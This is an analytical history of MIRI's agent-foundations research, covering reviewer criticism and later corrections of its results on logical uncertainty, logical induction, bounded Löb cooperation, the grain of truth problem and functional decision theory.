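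The adviser whose review was published reported no gaps either, and could follow the results "without too much difficulty". In working notes published with the review, the adviser was surprised that the theorem could be true at all when the outcomes are random, then guessed the explanation: EvOp ends up making the same predictions as the optimal forecaster, so it has the same losses whatever happens. The adviser considered the result close to obvious, because if one forecaster is already right about both short and long computations, learning from the short ones will identify it.

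The reviewer who checked the proof asked why the authors had not tried the simplest standard method, which averages the forecasters and gives more weight to those that have lost less. Soares answered that the coin example was designed to defeat it. After a long run of heads, the method would put nearly all its weight on the gambler who always says heads. Weighting old results differently from new ones can fix this in that example, but the authors describe another example where the runs grow much faster and the fix fails.

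### Disputes about what the results showed

MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) had announced the two papers in April as "perhaps our most significant results from the past year". MIRI said it could now solve each of the two subproblems in isolation. "Inductive Coherence" handled logical relationships between claims, and the unbounded-delays paper handled statistical patterns. MIRI also said that the second paper's algorithm would in time give the "right" probabilities to any "predictable" part of the sequence, though it meant this in a particular technical sense.

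The reviewer who had found the gaps doubted that the theorem supported this. If all the computations are of one type, the delays hardly matter, since a program can wait until it has enough results. If there are several types, the program needs to know which type it is facing, and the paper's model gives it only the order of events. Soares replied that MIRI wanted a program to face every possible computation and learn to predict the predictable ones. The program would see each computation's number in a list, when it halted and what it output. He agreed that this was very difficult and said the paper made such strong assumptions for that reason.

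Those assumptions are the main problem with the April sentence. "Predictable" has to mean that one of the forecasters is already making the best possible predictions. "Right" has a clear meaning in the theorem because its outcomes are random, so each has a true probability. Digits of π are not random, and Garrabrant and colleagues say they "sidestep" the question of which probabilities would be correct for those digits. They expected the result to carry over but lacked the definitions needed to prove it, and they warned that EvOp might still predict large computations badly. The announcement was therefore an overclaim, though a mild one, since it mentioned a technical sense and the paper stated the limits openly.

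One adviser questioned another sentence in the post, where Soares wrote that if a classical probability distribution covers statements that could be deduced in principle, the axioms of probability "force you to put probability either 0 or 1 on those statements". The adviser replied that this holds only for coherent distributions, which respect every logical relationship between statements, and that the paper seemed to cite work without that requirement.

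Soares called this "a good point" and said he had meant coherent distributions. He explained that someone could label one variable "φ" and another "not φ" and leave them unrelated without breaking any axiom, because the names are only labels. Such a distribution would be useless for reasoning about logic, so the correction does not undermine the motivation for the research.

### "Inductive Coherence": apparently correct, doubtfully important

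The reviewers of "Inductive Coherence" reported no errors. The paper proves that a program can give every sentence of arithmetic a probability and keep revising these probabilities so that, in the long run, they converge and fit together logically. The program also makes them converge along certain lists of sentences, such as one where each sentence implies the next.

One external reviewer wrote that the theorems "seem correct" but left the question about technical quality blank. Most of the review asked why anyone should want the property, and in particular why a decision-maker should care about lists in which each sentence implies the next. The program in the paper takes doubly exponential time, and someone who has to act early needs to know how close the current estimate is to the final one. The reviewer strongly suspected that no program could compute this. The reviewer also found it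 unclear what the final probability would mean for a sentence that arithmetic neither proves nor refutes, and saw no obvious way to include prior beliefs. The review described MIRI's researchers as "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities".

The other external reviewer considered the paper logically defensible but wanted natural examples in which its method gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not. Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness. He answered the concern about speed by saying that the best existing theories of ideal reasoning could not be computed at all, so even a program with doubly exponential running time was progress.

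An adviser thought the paper was better written than most conference submissions but doubted that it helped with safety. The property guarantees good behaviour only eventually, so a system could have it and still treat an unproved statement as certain, as long as it would correct itself given more time. The adviser preferred research like the work on Q-learning, a common training method that systematically overestimates how good a situation is. Researchers had found this flaw, designed a version without it, and improved the performance of real systems.

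Revising the proofs would not have answered any of these criticisms. Soares partly agreed with them, writing that neither paper was "particularly compelling on its own". MIRI was interested in the fact that the simplest ways of meeting the two goals did not fit together. Work on combining them led to logical induction.

### The verdict and Soares's predictions

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on its agenda and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. It summed up its advisers' discussion by comparing the total output with what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would do substantially better.

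The funder gave MIRI $500,000, after considering as much as $1.5 million a year for two years. Its reasons for giving anything included doubts about its own assessment, MIRI's early work explaining the problem of aligning AI, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. The funder said it could not settle its view of the logical induction result until MIRI had written up the result. MIRI commented on the reviews after the grant decision, so Taylor's clarifications could not have affected that decision.

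Before seeing the reviews, Soares had estimated how external reviewers would react to each paper:

| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Unbounded delays | 35% | 57% | 8% |
| Optimal Predictors | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| HOL | 25% | 65% | 10% |

Soares correctly predicted that most reviewers would be unimpressed, and that some would say the unbounded-delays paper ignored obvious simplifications from online learning. Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI had expected a lukewarm response whether or not it had made real progress, which makes that response weak evidence either way. But Soares had also written that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the unbounded-delays result incorrect, or if reviewers found serious technical flaws in any of the papers. The HOL paper got the best reception, though he had given it a 10% chance of a good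 one.

He also objected to the selection of papers. He regarded "Inductive Coherence" and the unbounded-delays paper as two halves of one result, but reviewers were assessing them separately, which left out the fifth result on his list, a solution to the "grain of truth" problem, which concerns agents that must learn to predict each other. He thought it would impress reviewers more than the HOL paper or "Optimal Predictors", and gave it at least a 40% chance of a good reception. His objection somewhat weakens the comparison with a graduate student, which depends on what was in the sample, but it doesn't affect the gaps in Lemma 7.

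### Dewey's assessment in 2017

*MIRI update and fundraising case* traced part of the disagreement to the broader question of whether advanced AI could be aligned without new methods that rested on firmer theory than machine learning did. MIRI was relatively pessimistic that it could. Open Philanthropy had promised to explain its reservations at more length. Dewey (2017) did so in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, after he and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down the case for this research. "Highly reliable agent design" was MIRI's name for the part of its agenda that included all five results.

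Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that a mistake in the design of an advanced AI could be catastrophic. But he knew of no case where a complete theory of this kind had helped anyone build or repair a real AI system. He thought mature work of this type had about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI if they had little other alignment research to draw on. He lowered this to about 10% to account for other approaches, especially training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

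He used the 2016 reviews mainly as evidence that few AI researchers found the work promising. He decided that MIRI's position outside academia and its unusual writing style probably did not explain this, because the reviewers had described the papers accurately and some had praised the HOL paper, which he would not have expected from people who were simply dismissive. He gave most weight to the advisers, whom he knew better than the external reviewers.

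MIRI's decision theory also had fewer supporters among philosophers than he would have expected of promising work, but in this case he was "pretty sure" that the work was a very significant step forward. He attributed the lack of support to social dynamics and poor communication. His main evidence was conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had studied the theory seriously, and the absence of good objections.

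## 2016 to 2026: what peer review and revision did to the main published theorems

Logical induction, the one result on MIRI's list that no external reviewer saw, became public in September 2016. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as that of PA, and revises those probabilities daily. The program receives theorems slowly. On day n, for example, it might have everything that PA can prove in at most n characters. It is meant to assign sensible probabilities long before the proofs arrive.

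### A market that no trader can beat

"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 40% means anyone can buy or sell a share for 40 cents. A trader is a method for choosing what to buy and sell each day based on the prices so far. It is efficient if the time it needs to work out its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

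"Logical Induction" values a trader's shares on a given day under every labelling of sentences as true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses, across all days and all such labellings, have a fixed limit but its possible gains do not. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

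Many good properties follow from this condition. Suppose a share of a sentence costs 40 cents and a share of its double negation costs 50 cents. One trader in the paper buys a tenth of a share of the cheaper sentence and sells a tenth of a share of the more expensive one. It makes 1 cent without risk, because the two sentences are either both true or both false. If the gap never closed, the trader would make a cent every day, so a market that meets the criterion must close it.

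*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if shares paid out only when a proof arrived, their prices would only estimate whether each sentence is provable. If gains that no proof has confirmed also count, a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes can keep a probability between 0 and 1.

A paradox can arise when prices depend on traders who respond to those prices. For example, suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Below 50 cents the sentence is true, so traders should buy it. At 50 cents or more it is false, so they should sell. "Logical Induction" therefore requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

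The program that meets the criterion first combines the efficient traders into a single firm, adding more each day. It limits how much each can lose and scales down their orders so that the firm's total possible loss is finite. It then searches for prices that limit what the firm's orders for that day could gain to 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the orders are continuous. The firm can therefore never gain more than $1 in total. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm would exploit it too, since it includes a scaled-down copy of that trader.

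### What the authors claimed, and what happened to the claims

The paper proves that the probabilities become coherent in the limit and that the program learns many patterns before it can prove them. For example, if nobody can efficiently predict the distant digits of π, the program eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit is a 7. The paper calls this a "partial solution" to logical uncertainty. It states that the algorithm is impractical, does not decide what to think about, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run or in the limit.

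*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) is a condensed version of the 2016 paper, published at TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge. The abstract now opens with the criterion instead of the algorithm, but the criterion itself did not change. The full paper has had at least five versions on arXiv, and the fifth still calls the result a partial solution and warns that it is impractical.

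In 2016, Open Philanthropy noted MIRI's view that logical induction was more impressive than its older work. Open Philanthropy's next grant to MIRI, in October 2017, was for $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively. A sceptic lost a $1,000 bet, made at even odds, that Open Philanthropy's next assessment of MIRI's research would be no more favourable.

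### Whether the criterion is too weak

The main public criticism came in 2017 from a blogger called nostalgebraist. A reader linked the essay on the research forum, in a thread titled *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, and nostalgebraist joined in under the name IAFF User 240. The critic did not dispute the theorems, but objected that the criterion addresses only whether a trader can make unlimited profits, not how soon the market corrects the mistake the trader is exploiting.

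The program has added only finitely many traders by any given day. If someone changed it to stop adding traders after a number it would not reach in a human lifetime, it would lose the paper's guarantees, but nobody alive would see it give a different answer. The critic compared the criterion to a method that looks for a function's zero by trying every fraction in an arbitrary order. Both that method and Newton's method eventually get as close to the zero as anyone likes, but only Newton's method is useful.

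A researcher on the forum, who had applied similar constructions to forecasting, replied that half of theoretical computer science is long-run results and that the paper was meant to show that its goals were achievable. The researcher agreed that the property was too weak by itself, but thought that proving it was a necessary first step and that the program probably had stronger properties.

Another reply explained why no deadline could apply to all traders at once. The market will always assign a very low probability to some true sentences, and some trader will have one of them written into its code. If that sentence costs a tenth of a cent, the trader multiplies its money a thousandfold once the proof arrives. The proofs do limit how much each trader can win in total. A trader that starts with a thousandth of the firm's money can multiply it by about a thousand at most. This limits how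 many costly mistakes the market makes, but not when it makes them. The writer of the reply conceded that the paper did not make this explicit, and that its comparison of traders to a standard way of combining several predictors was confusing.

A third participant strengthened the criticism by showing that no program can calculate how long to wait before the probability of a given sentence is close to its final value. If one could, a program could wait until each sentence's probability was within 25 percentage points of its final value, then sort the sentences by whether their probabilities were above or below 50%. This would separate every provable sentence from every refutable one, which no program can do. The argument applies to any program whose probabilities become coherent in the limit, so it also confirms what an external reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" had suspected in 2016.

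The critic and the first researcher roughly agreed in the end. The critic accepted that the construction might inspire practical algorithms, but saw nothing in the theorem to make this more likely. The criticism is sound, but it does not show that the paper overclaimed, since the authors had stated the limitation themselves. It shows how much work remains to get from meeting the criterion to reasoning well in the time available.

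The program's probabilities settle down over time, but a forum contributor later found that a market using the final probabilities from the first day would fail the criterion. Roughly, this is because a trader could go down an endless list of sentences that PA leaves open in every combination, picking whichever answer the market considers less likely given the answers already picked. A share that pays $1 if the first answer is true costs at most 50 cents, one that pays $1 if the first two are both true costs at most 25 cents, and so on, so the trader can buy all of these shares for $1. If every answer is true, which no theorem ever rules out, every share pays $1 and the winnings are unlimited. The program avoids this problem by adjusting its prices to what traders do.

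One researcher found this puzzling but not damning. The researcher thought the paper was wrong to define the criterion for a single stream of theorems, since the point of the method is that it works for any stream. A looser criterion would allow constant prices, but the researcher recalled from memory a theorem that any method meeting it for every stream would also meet the original one. The researcher gave Sam Eisenstat most of the credit for the proof. When a reader asked later, nobody had written it up.

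### Programs that read each other's code

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read each other's source code before they choose. A program can safely cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but it would then defect against a program that differed by a single character.

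Their alternative, FairBot, cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, although mutual defection looks just as consistent. PA can verify that a proof of FairBot's cooperation would make it cooperate, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that it does. They credited this result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

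FairBot searches proofs of every length, which no real program can do. The paper justified this by asserting that all its tools had "equivalently useful bounded versions", so all its theorems would hold for real programs with suitable settings. Two of its authors had checked the results with a computer program, but it calculated what the unlimited agents would do, so it could not test this assertion.

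Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, wrote in his blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that several people had told him they expected limited agents to behave in the same way. He had never seen a satisfactory proof, so he wrote one. An earlier forum discussion of a bounded Löb's theorem had shown why the details matter. A reader pointed out that an inefficient formal system might need very long proofs for simple facts about programs, and the author agreed to add an explicit assumption.

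Critch posted a proof of the following theorem as a preprint in February 2016. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that grows fast enough as k increases. Suppose PA proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof no longer than f(k), then p(k) is true. Then PA proves p(k) for every k beyond some number.

For FairBot, p(k) says that a version with search limit k cooperates with its copy. Once k is large enough, PA has a proof of this that fits within the limit, because the proof only has to show what would follow if the search succeeded. Writing k in that proof takes about as many characters as k has digits, whereas a proof that went through the other copy's entire search would be too long. A second theorem extends this to agents with different code, provided that each cooperates whenever it can find a short enough proof that the other will.

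*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes an agent that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. If it can search only proofs of up to 10 characters, it cooperates with an opponent that always defects, because no proof is that short, but with a limit of a billion characters it finds the proof and defects. The bounded theorem also implies that, with a large enough limit, this apparently generous agent defects against its own copy. A proof that it defects would make it defect, so PA has such a proof. For the same reason, an agent that defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation will cooperate with its copy.

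### An objection, a journal and a qualification

In *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem* (July 2016), Stevens objected to the fourth version of the preprint. The axioms of PA are true of the ordinary numbers, but also of systems that contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. Stevens accepted that the theorem might be correct but worried that its threshold might be one of these extra numbers, in which case two real FairBots would never search far enough to cooperate.

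The objection fails, and the theorem needed no repair on this point, because Critch's theorem first fixes an ordinary number and then states that PA proves p(k) for every k above it. Even if PA proved only that some threshold exists, an ordinary threshold would still exist as long as PA is sound, because whatever PA proves would then be true of the ordinary numbers.

*A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch, 2019) appeared online in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* on 2 April 2019. Its abstract presents the same two main results as the preprint's, but in more restrained terms. The preprint's abstract claimed "powerful implications" for game theory, while the journal's says that the cooperation theorem "illustrates a capacity" to outperform classical equilibria. The journal's abstract also explains that an unexploitable agent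 never cooperates while its opponent defects.

Critch also changed the reference list. He removed works on decision theory, a work by the game theorist Thomas Schelling and an open letter. He added George Boolos's textbook on provability logic, a book on the proof-checking language Metamath, and Pavel Pudlák's 1986 study of how long certain proofs about consistency must be. In the published article, he places the theorem more firmly in logic and claims less significance for it.

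In 2022, Critch and colleagues also qualified the 2014 assertion about bounded versions, writing that it was unclear to them whether existing results in logic were adequate to establish bounded versions of all the 2014 agents. The assertion may still be true, but Barasz and colleagues overclaimed by presenting it as established without giving a proof. Critch's theorem covers only some of the agents.

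According to the 2022 paper, several reviewers of earlier drafts also remarked that results of this type seemed to require agents written in a specially designed programming language. The published version explains that proofs in PA can describe programs in any language, and notes that readers disagree sharply about whether this was already obvious.

The claim of robustness also has limits. FairBots can cooperate even if they use different formal systems, as long as the systems share enough basic reasoning. But the 2014 paper recommended a more cautious agent, PrudentBot, which also checks that its opponent would defect against an agent that always defects. PrudentBot must make this second check in a system stronger than PA, or it cannot cooperate with its own copy. *Comparing Payor & Löb* later criticised this sensitivity to proof strength. A difference between two systems that an agent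 trusts almost equally can decide whether agents cooperate.

*some constructions for proof based cooperation without loeb* proposed five ways to get cooperation without Löb's theorem. A comment then led its author to add a note that they might be closer to Löb's theorem than they had seemed. *Theory Loeb* proves the ordinary, unbounded theorem in Isabelle, a program that verifies each step of a formal argument, by making small changes to the checked proofs of Gödel's theorems.

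### The grain of truth

The "grain of truth" result, which Soares had wanted Open Philanthropy to review, addresses a problem from a 1993 paper by the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. Players in an endlessly repeated game start with beliefs about each other's strategies and update them by Bayes' rule. The grain of truth is the probability a player initially gives to the others' actual strategies. If it is at least 1%, no event can be more than 100 times as likely as the player thought, so the player's predictions improve with experience.

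It is hard to find a large set of strategies that each player can consider possible and that also contains each player's best response to their beliefs about the others. A strategy designed to do well against everything in a set tends to be more complicated than anything in it, so the other players will have ruled it out. A set with one equilibrium strategy for each player avoids this problem but leaves the players nothing to learn. Later authors proved that many more interesting sets cannot meet both requirements.

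*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses strategies that can consult a reflective oracle, the imaginary device that can predict even programs that consult it. The paper proves that one such oracle is limit-computable. This means a program can approach the oracle's answers, but, as with Demski's prior, its output doesn't show how close it is.

A reflective oracle therefore cannot be used to determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops. If it could, a program could calculate the oracle's answer about that same program and then do the opposite. Because the oracle answers some questions at random, programs cannot get enough information from it to do this.

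The correction came nine years later, when two of the original authors, Leike and Taylor, joined Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter on a much longer version, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They credit the conference paper with the first solution to the grain of truth problem, but say that it "did not fully correctly formulate or prove" a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's version.

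The 2016 paper concentrated on players who do not know the rules of the game. A player who always takes the action that looks best may never try the alternatives and so never learn what they do. The paper therefore used Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely it seems, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Kalai and Lehrer's players know the game and maximise their expected payoff, so a theorem about players who use Thompson sampling does not settle what happens to them.

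Wyeth and colleagues treat known and unknown games separately. For known games, they require that the set of strategies include a player's best response, and that the player assign positive probability to anything that has a positive probability of happening. They then prove that players who maximise expected payoff in a repeated game approach an equilibrium in which nobody could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. For unknown games, they impose the stronger condition that the player assign positive probability to the exact combination of game and opponents. The 2016 conclusion about Thompson sampling still stands, with fuller proofs.

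The conference paper's title had therefore overstated what its theorems proved, at least for the problem as Kalai and Lehrer posed it. Most of the other changes are extensions. The 2016 oracles gave yes-or-no answers, while the new ones can handle larger sets of symbols and keep actions separate from observations. Another extension is an agent that predicts its own future behaviour consistently. All the new strategies, like the 2016 oracle, are limit-computable.

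## 2017 to 2026: functional decision theory before journal referees and philosophers

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares define a rule for making choices, apply it to nine imagined dilemmas, and argue that people who follow it get more of what they want than people who follow rival rules. The paper has no new theorem for a referee to check. Some objections to it concern false or unproved statements, and others concern what it is rational to do, which a referee cannot settle.

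### The rule and the claim

An agent's beliefs can be drawn as a diagram with a node for each fact and arrows from each fact to the facts that depend on it. To evaluate an act, a CDT agent changes the node for its own act, follows the arrows leading out of it, and leaves the rest of the diagram alone. An FDT agent's diagram has an additional node for the output of its decision procedure, and the agent changes that node instead. In Newcomb's problem, arrows lead from this node to both the agent's act and the predictor's prediction, so the two change together.

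In symbols, an FDT agent picks the action a that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

Here V is utility, P is the agent's probabilities, G is the diagram, x is what the agent has observed, and "do" means setting a node's value directly. The observations determine only which node the agent sets, and don't rule out scenarios in which it would have observed something else.

In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers a lift in return for $1,000, payable in the city. She can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and the agent values its life at $1,000,000. Once in the city, a CDT agent refuses to pay because it would gain nothing by paying. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) also refuses, because losing $1,000 would be bad news. An FDT agent pays because it compares whole policies. If the driver is right 99% of the time about both kinds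 of agent, agents that would pay lose $10,990 on average, while agents that would refuse lose $990,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT "maximizes agents' utility more reliably than CDT or EDT". They admit that somebody could always punish people for using FDT, so they limit the comparison to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the dilemma at hand. They cannot think of a fair problem in which FDT loses, but have no formal definition of fairness.

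### A referee publishes his report

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, online by January 2019, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz wrote that he had refereed the functional decision theory paper for a philosophy journal and recommended heavy revision and resubmission. The editors rejected it because it had already been revised once and still had serious problems.

Schwarz thought the paper made a significant point, but he objected that it was unclear, neglected earlier work and did not support its main claims. He also considered some of FDT's advice "insane". He did not count this against publication, because he is rarely convinced by the papers he reads.

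In a common version of causal decision theory, the value of an act depends on what would happen if the agent performed it. Schwarz found that the manuscript often described FDT in the same way, but elsewhere asked what would happen if FDT recommended the act. The two questions can have different answers. Suppose you can see that a box is empty. You would get nothing if you took only that box, but if FDT recommended taking only that box, a good predictor would probably have filled it.

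The arXiv text, dated May 2018, has the same fault. Its general formula for expected utility uses the probability of each outcome in a scenario "where the action a is executed". But FDT often evaluates an action using scenarios in which the agent never performs it.

In the paper's blackmail case, for example, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and she wrongly predicts payment with probability 0.0009. To evaluate refusing, an FDT agent supposes that its procedure outputs "refuse" when it gets a blackmail letter. In that scenario, it gets no letter 99.91% of the time and so has nothing to refuse.

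This mistake is easy to fix. Schwarz recommended stating throughout that FDT evaluates an act by supposing that FDT outputs it. The rule with the diagram already works this way, so the change would not affect FDT's advice in any of the nine dilemmas.

**Supposing the impossible.** A decision procedure can give only one output for a given input, so supposing that it gives a different one is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Schwarz knew of no good theory of such suppositions. Mathematicians make them in proofs by contradiction, but they accept whatever follows, however absurd. FDT recommends taking only one box in Newcomb's problem, so by that standard, supposing that it recommends taking both would imply that the opaque box is empty and also contains a million dollars. Spurious proofs had caused the same trouble for UDT.

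Schwarz also asked what else the agent should hold fixed when it supposes that FDT gives a different answer to one problem. If FDT's answers to other problems change too, FDT might recommend an act in that problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge most of this. They describe the operation they would ideally use and admit that "it's not clear how to define" it. They therefore take the diagram as given, as CDT does with its causal diagram, and say that constructing it may be the largest open problem for their theory. Leaving a gap they disclose is not an error, but they overclaim in the introduction by praising FDT's "practical feasibility" when nobody knows whether an agent could construct the diagram at all.

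Schwarz suggested that the agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is possible. He wrote that the authors gave no reason to avoid this. The May 2018 text does discuss a similar idea, in which an agent imagines using a different decision function. It argues that this agent must still imagine that everyone who predicts its actual function predicts something else, which is just as impossible.

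This reply is weak if the predictor examined the agent in person, because if the agent had been different, the predictor would have examined that different agent and predicted accordingly. The reply is stronger in a prisoner's dilemma against a twin in another room. FDT recommends cooperation only if both prisoners change, and supposing that one is a different kind of agent gives no obvious reason to suppose that the other is too.

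**Joyce's theorem.** A representation theorem shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. James Joyce published one in 1999 that covers CDT and EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares say it also applies to FDT, because FDT differs from CDT only in what the agent supposes when it weighs its options.

Schwarz replied that FDT conflicts with the theorem's first two conditions. These require that the agent's probabilities remain coherent when it supposes an act, and that it be certain, under that supposition, that the act takes place. FDT violates the second condition in the blackmail case. Under the supposition that FDT outputs "refuse", the probability that the agent actually refuses is only 0.09%, so the claim is false as it stands.

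One could try to repair it by treating the procedure's output, instead of the physical act, as what the agent chooses. Supposing that an output occurs does make that output certain. Coherence is harder to restore. The diagram gives ordinary probabilities as long as the agent treats its own output as an unexplained fact. If the agent's beliefs also include the arithmetic that determines the output, it ends up certain of the arithmetic and equally certain that one of the arithmetic's consequences is false. The theorem might still hold for agents with suitably limited beliefs, but someone would have to state and prove that version. The paper supports its claim with quotations from Joyce and an analogy between FDT and CDT.

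### Whether FDT agents do better

Schwarz's main remaining objection was that "outperforms" depends on how one measures performance. In the blackmail case, the blackmailer always targets a CDT agent because she knows it will pay $1,000. An FDT agent refuses to pay and loses $1,000,000 on the rare occasions when she makes a mistake, an average loss of $900. FDT therefore does better on average across everyone the blackmailer considers, but CDT does far better among people who already hold the letter.

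An engineer designing an agent for its whole lifetime would care about the first measure. Schwarz accepted that this measure makes sense but invented a case, Procreation, to show that FDT can fail by it. A man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man might never have been born, and he would rather live miserably than not exist.

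Suppose a good life is worth 100, a miserable life 80, and never being born 0. Suppose also that half of the people who face this choice have a father who faced it and followed FDT, and that nobody can tell which half they are in. If FDT recommended not having a child, half of them would never be born and the other half would have good lives, for an average of 50. If it recommended having a child, all of them would live miserable lives, worth 80. So FDT recommends having the child, and with these values it does so whenever the chance of having such a father is above 20%.

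A CDT agent reasons that he already exists, has no child, and gets 100. An engineer designing only this man would therefore choose CDT, because nothing about his character could have influenced his father. An FDT agent counts his father's choice anyway, because he supposes a change in what FDT recommends to everyone.

| Whose results count | FDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: people holding the letter | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000 |
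| Blackmail: everyone the blackmailer considers | −$900 | −$1,000 |
| Procreation: one man, already alive | 80 | 100 |
| Procreation: everyone, if all follow the same theory and the never-born count as 0 | 80 | 50 |

Schwarz wrote in the comments that he could see no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in Procreation. The last row gives one, but it depends on counting people who never exist. If we count only people who exist, a population of CDT agents would average 100.

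Two commenters argued that the case is impossible. They said the first man in the family line had no FDT father, so he would not have had a child, and the line would never have started. Schwarz answered that he had assumed only that the man has reason to believe his father faced the same choice. The version above avoids the problem because the first man in a line can't tell that he is first, so he has the same evidence as everyone else and makes the same choice.

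A cleaner case came out of the comments in May 2020. Alice pays Fred for walking her dog and later asks for $9 back. Before paying him, she works out whether FDT would advise him to return it. If so, she pays him $20, and otherwise she pays him $10. FDT advises returning the $9 because Fred then ends up with $11, whereas he would have only $10 if FDT advised keeping it. So Alice pays $20, whatever theory Fred follows. If he follows FDT he ends up with $11, and if he follows CDT he keeps all $20.

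Defenders can answer that Alice has rigged the game by consulting FDT in particular. If she consulted whatever theory Fred follows, a CDT Fred would get only $10, less than $11. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly in a footnote about a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of the FDT agent. They would compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent in a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of the CDT agent. But they admit they have no general method for translating games in this way.

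They also can't exclude Procreation just because the outcome depends on somebody else's choice, since that is also true of the prisoner's dilemma with a twin, one of their main examples. Nobody can test the claim that FDT wins every fair problem until somebody defines "fair" without favouring one theory, so presenting that claim as a reason to prefer FDT was an overclaim.

### What changed in the two texts

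The manuscript that Schwarz refereed differs from the May 2018 arXiv text. He quotes its claim that FDT "performs at least as well as CDT and EDT" in fair dilemmas, whereas the arXiv text states only that FDT "does appear to be superior". The manuscript's definition of a fair dilemma also let the outcome depend on the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior", a phrase missing from the arXiv definition. Without that phrase, the blackmail case arguably isn't fair, because whether a letter arrives depends on what the agent would do if one came. Schwarz doesn't date the manuscript, so these differences can't be treated as replies to him.

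Some of his other complaints are less serious for the arXiv text. He objected that the authors attacked EDT with simple medical examples that its defenders had already answered. The arXiv text calls the best-known of these, the smoking lesion, "badly confused", recommends that philosophers abandon it, and offers different cases against EDT. He also complained that the authors did not mention Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory or David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*. The arXiv text cites a 1994 article by Gauthier as a forerunner, but not his book or Fisher's work. It still contains the mixed suppositions, the claim about Joyce's theorem and the undefined notion of fairness.

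Yudkowsky and Soares also make several small slips that Schwarz's published complaints do not mention, though none affects the argument. They write that the FDT agent would pay the blackmailer if her error rate were 0.011%. Refusing would then cost only $110 on average, less than the payment, so the agent should still refuse. They probably meant 0.11%, which gives $1,100. In Newcomb's problem, they value taking one box at $999,000 for the EDT agent and $990,000 for the FDT agent, though both have a 99% chance of $1,000,000. They also ask a CDT agent who took both boxes what would have happened "if he had taken both boxes".

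Schwarz has edited his own post as well. In one of his examples, a blackmail victim could avoid ruin by paying $1. In January 2019, the first commenter pointed out that an FDT agent would never face this choice if the blackmailer always predicted correctly. Schwarz has since added a bracketed note specifying that the blackmailer can make mistakes and that the victim will never be in a similar situation again.

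In October 2022, another commenter correctly objected that FDT would pay the $1 if the blackmailer made enough mistakes. If ruin costs $1,000,000, FDT pays whenever the error rate is above one in a million. Schwarz replied that his example needed only a sufficiently reliable blackmailer. The commenter had quoted the words "is not infallible" from the note's description of the blackmailer, which now continues "but extremely reliable". The comment is the only sign that the wording changed. Another undated edit refers readers to two more cases in which Schwarz thinks CDT does better.

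### MacAskill's bomb

William MacAskill, a philosopher, wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) to help explain why many people in the LessWrong community took FDT seriously and academic decision theorists did not. In his main example, you choose between two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb, and taking the left one will burn you to death. The right one is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated you and put the bomb in the left box because she predicted you would take the right one. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

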